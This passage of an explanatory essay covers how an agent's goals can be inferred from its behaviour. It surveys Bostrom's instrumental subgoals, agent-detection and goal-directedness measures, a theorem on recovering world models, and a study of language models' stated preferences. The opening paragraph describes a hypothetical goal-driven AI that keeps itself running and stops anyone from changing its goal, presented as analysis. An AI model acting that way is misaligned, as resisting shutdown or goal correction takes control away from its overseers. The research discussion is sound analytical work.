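Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some subgoals, such as survival, are useful for so many final goals that we can predict an intelligent agent will pursue them even if we know almost nothing about what it ultimately wants. An AI whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay would have a reason to keep itself running, since it couldn't count if it were shut down. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because a future version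 with a different goal would stop counting.

The same fact makes these subgoals poor evidence of an agent's final goal. Bostrom mentions filing a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's main aim is equally likely to be sailing round the world or bringing up his children well, and that 95 per cent of such sailors and 97 per cent of such parents file their tax returns. Learning that he has filed his raises the probability that his main aim is bringing up his children from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent. If 20 per cent of the sailors but only 0.1 per cent of the parents buy a sextant, learning that he has bought one makes it 99.5 per cent likely that his main aim is sailing.

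Survival also shows why it matters whether a goal is final. Bostrom notes that people usually value their own survival for its own sake. A person and the sand-counting AI might both escape from a burning building, but the AI would have much less reason to leave if someone else would reliably finish the counting.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Dennett's test compares explanations by how well they predict, and researchers have turned this into numbers. Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent instead of a "device". A device follows a rule that connects each situation directly to an action. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting with equal odds,

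P(agent) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. It can be described as an agent that could be heading for any of the balloons, or as a device that reacts only to its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations.

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each of which is the only best move toward the red balloon and a poor move toward the others. Orseau and colleagues' formulas give this behaviour a probability of about 0.023 if the triangle is an agent. If the triangle goes straight through empty cells, the same situation occurs ten times with the same response, so the probability for a device is 0.0035 and the triangle is 87 per cent likely to be an agent. If the route winds through five different situations, each occurring twice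 with the same response, a device needs a separate reaction for each situation, while one goal still explains every turn. The probability for a device therefore drops to 0.00001, and the triangle is more than 99.9 per cent likely to be an agent.

These figures depend on which goals and rules the observer considers. The method also allows an agent to switch balloons, as long as it rarely does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

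*Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that the method has trouble in simple settings with few possible behaviours. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, which is what the locked gate tests. A thermostat with crossed wires fails this test because it keeps cooling a cold room, whereas a person in the same room would soon try the other switch.

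In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect agents, they take each level of success the system could have and predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it. They then use the prediction that best fits the system's actual behaviour.

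In their example, some cheese is equally likely to be to the left or the right of a mouse, and the mouse goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese is that it will go toward the cheese with probability 0.8. A standard way to score such a prediction is to average the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

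Guessing at random gives a score of log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

A mouse that always turned left would score 0 for the goal of getting cheese, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. It would get the cheese half the time, as a mouse moving at random would, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help us predict what it does. For the goal of being on the left, it would score 0.69. The measure therefore depends on which goals we try.

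A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, which is a small version of the problem of the bad chess player. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and they describe a way to make such scores negative. The score also can't separate a means from its end when the two always go together. Going to the side with the cheese always gets the mouse the cheese, so the goal of being on that side and the goal of getting the cheese have the same score.

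### What competence implies about an agent's model of the world

An agent plans by using a goal and a model of the world to choose its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour and a model of the world to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues prove a result for the remaining case, inferring an agent's model of the world from its behaviour and goals.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and unchanging probabilities of moving between them. The agent can observe every state, can reach each one from any other, and always has at least two actions. It can be given any goal made of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such goals. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

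One method is to have the agent choose between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of attempts. An experimenter tells it to open the door either more than 50 times in 100 attempts or at most 50 times, and to show by its first action which goal it will try for. A competent robot will choose "more than 50". If the experimenter then raises the number, the robot will switch to "at most" at about 70, which reveals how often the door opens.

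If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a transition has a probability of 50 per cent and the agent fails 20 per cent of the time, the error is at most 25 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals with 11 subgoals, and about 8 points for one that can handle 101. An agent that can carry out long sequences must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment. Agents that are good only at reaching goals in a single step need not have learned much, and Richens and colleagues prove that their behaviour gives no information about these probabilities.

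They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could work the model out from its behaviour, even if the agent doesn't use the model to plan. A table of reflexes would contain one too if it was good enough to reach every goal on request, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether an agent plans. The model recovered this way gives the real probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues show that the same method would recover the agent's own model if we assumed instead that the agent acted competently according to that model.

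Here the experimenter chooses the goals, so the agent's choices reveal probabilities, whereas Ann's and Ben's preferences alone couldn't show which of them thought rain more likely. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't show what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. It also covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. Judging by its title, a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), seems to remove this second limit.

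### What language models say they prefer

A language model's answers to questions about its preferences are another kind of behaviour an observer can study. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They generally asked each question ten times and reversed the order of the options, because a model with no clear preference tended to pick the same option letter whichever outcome it stood for. They then calculated the utilities that best fitted each model's choices.

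To find out whether the models valued some states for what they led to, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. For example, the starting states might be working hard, with a 70 per cent chance of leading to a promotion, and coasting, with a 20 per cent chance. If a model gives promotion a utility of 10 and no promotion 0, and values working hard and coasting only for what they lead to, working hard should have a utility of 7 and coasting 2.

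For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues fitted rewards for the final states to the model's utilities and measured the remaining error. The error was substantially smaller in more capable models. When they used unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely, the error stayed high.

The comparison with unrealistic probabilities shows that the method wouldn't fit just any set of utilities, but it doesn't show that the models valued hard work as a means. People speak well of both hard work and promotion, and a model that had merely learned to rate both highly would also fit the realistic probabilities better than the reversed ones. The association theory of Fishbach and her colleagues predicts a similar pattern in people.

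A better test would break the link between hard work and promotion. A researcher could tell a model that a company chooses whom to promote by drawing lots, then ask it to compare working hard there with coasting. If the model valued hard work only as a means to promotion, the utility of hard work should fall to that of coasting. A model that still preferred hard work might value it for its own sake, or for some other result such as learning a skill.

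Another difficulty is that the questions describe the options as "observations about the state of the world" and ask which implied state the model would prefer. This is close to Jeffrey's desirability, which measures how welcome something is as news. A model could therefore give a starting state a high utility because it is a sign of the good outcome, as the morning walk was a sign of a long life, without treating it as a way to cause that outcome.

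Other results suggest that the utilities are more than noise. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In more capable models, the utility of an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, was closer to the value Jeffrey's rule requires, which is the average utility of the ways it could happen. GPT-4o's preferences changed little when the researchers reworded the questions or translated them into six other languages.

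Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But this compares one kind of answer with another, and a model gives up nothing by naming a painting. A test closer to the rat's lever would give the model a task with a limited number of steps, let it use some of them to pursue the outcome its answers favour, and check whether it stopped once those steps no longer helped.
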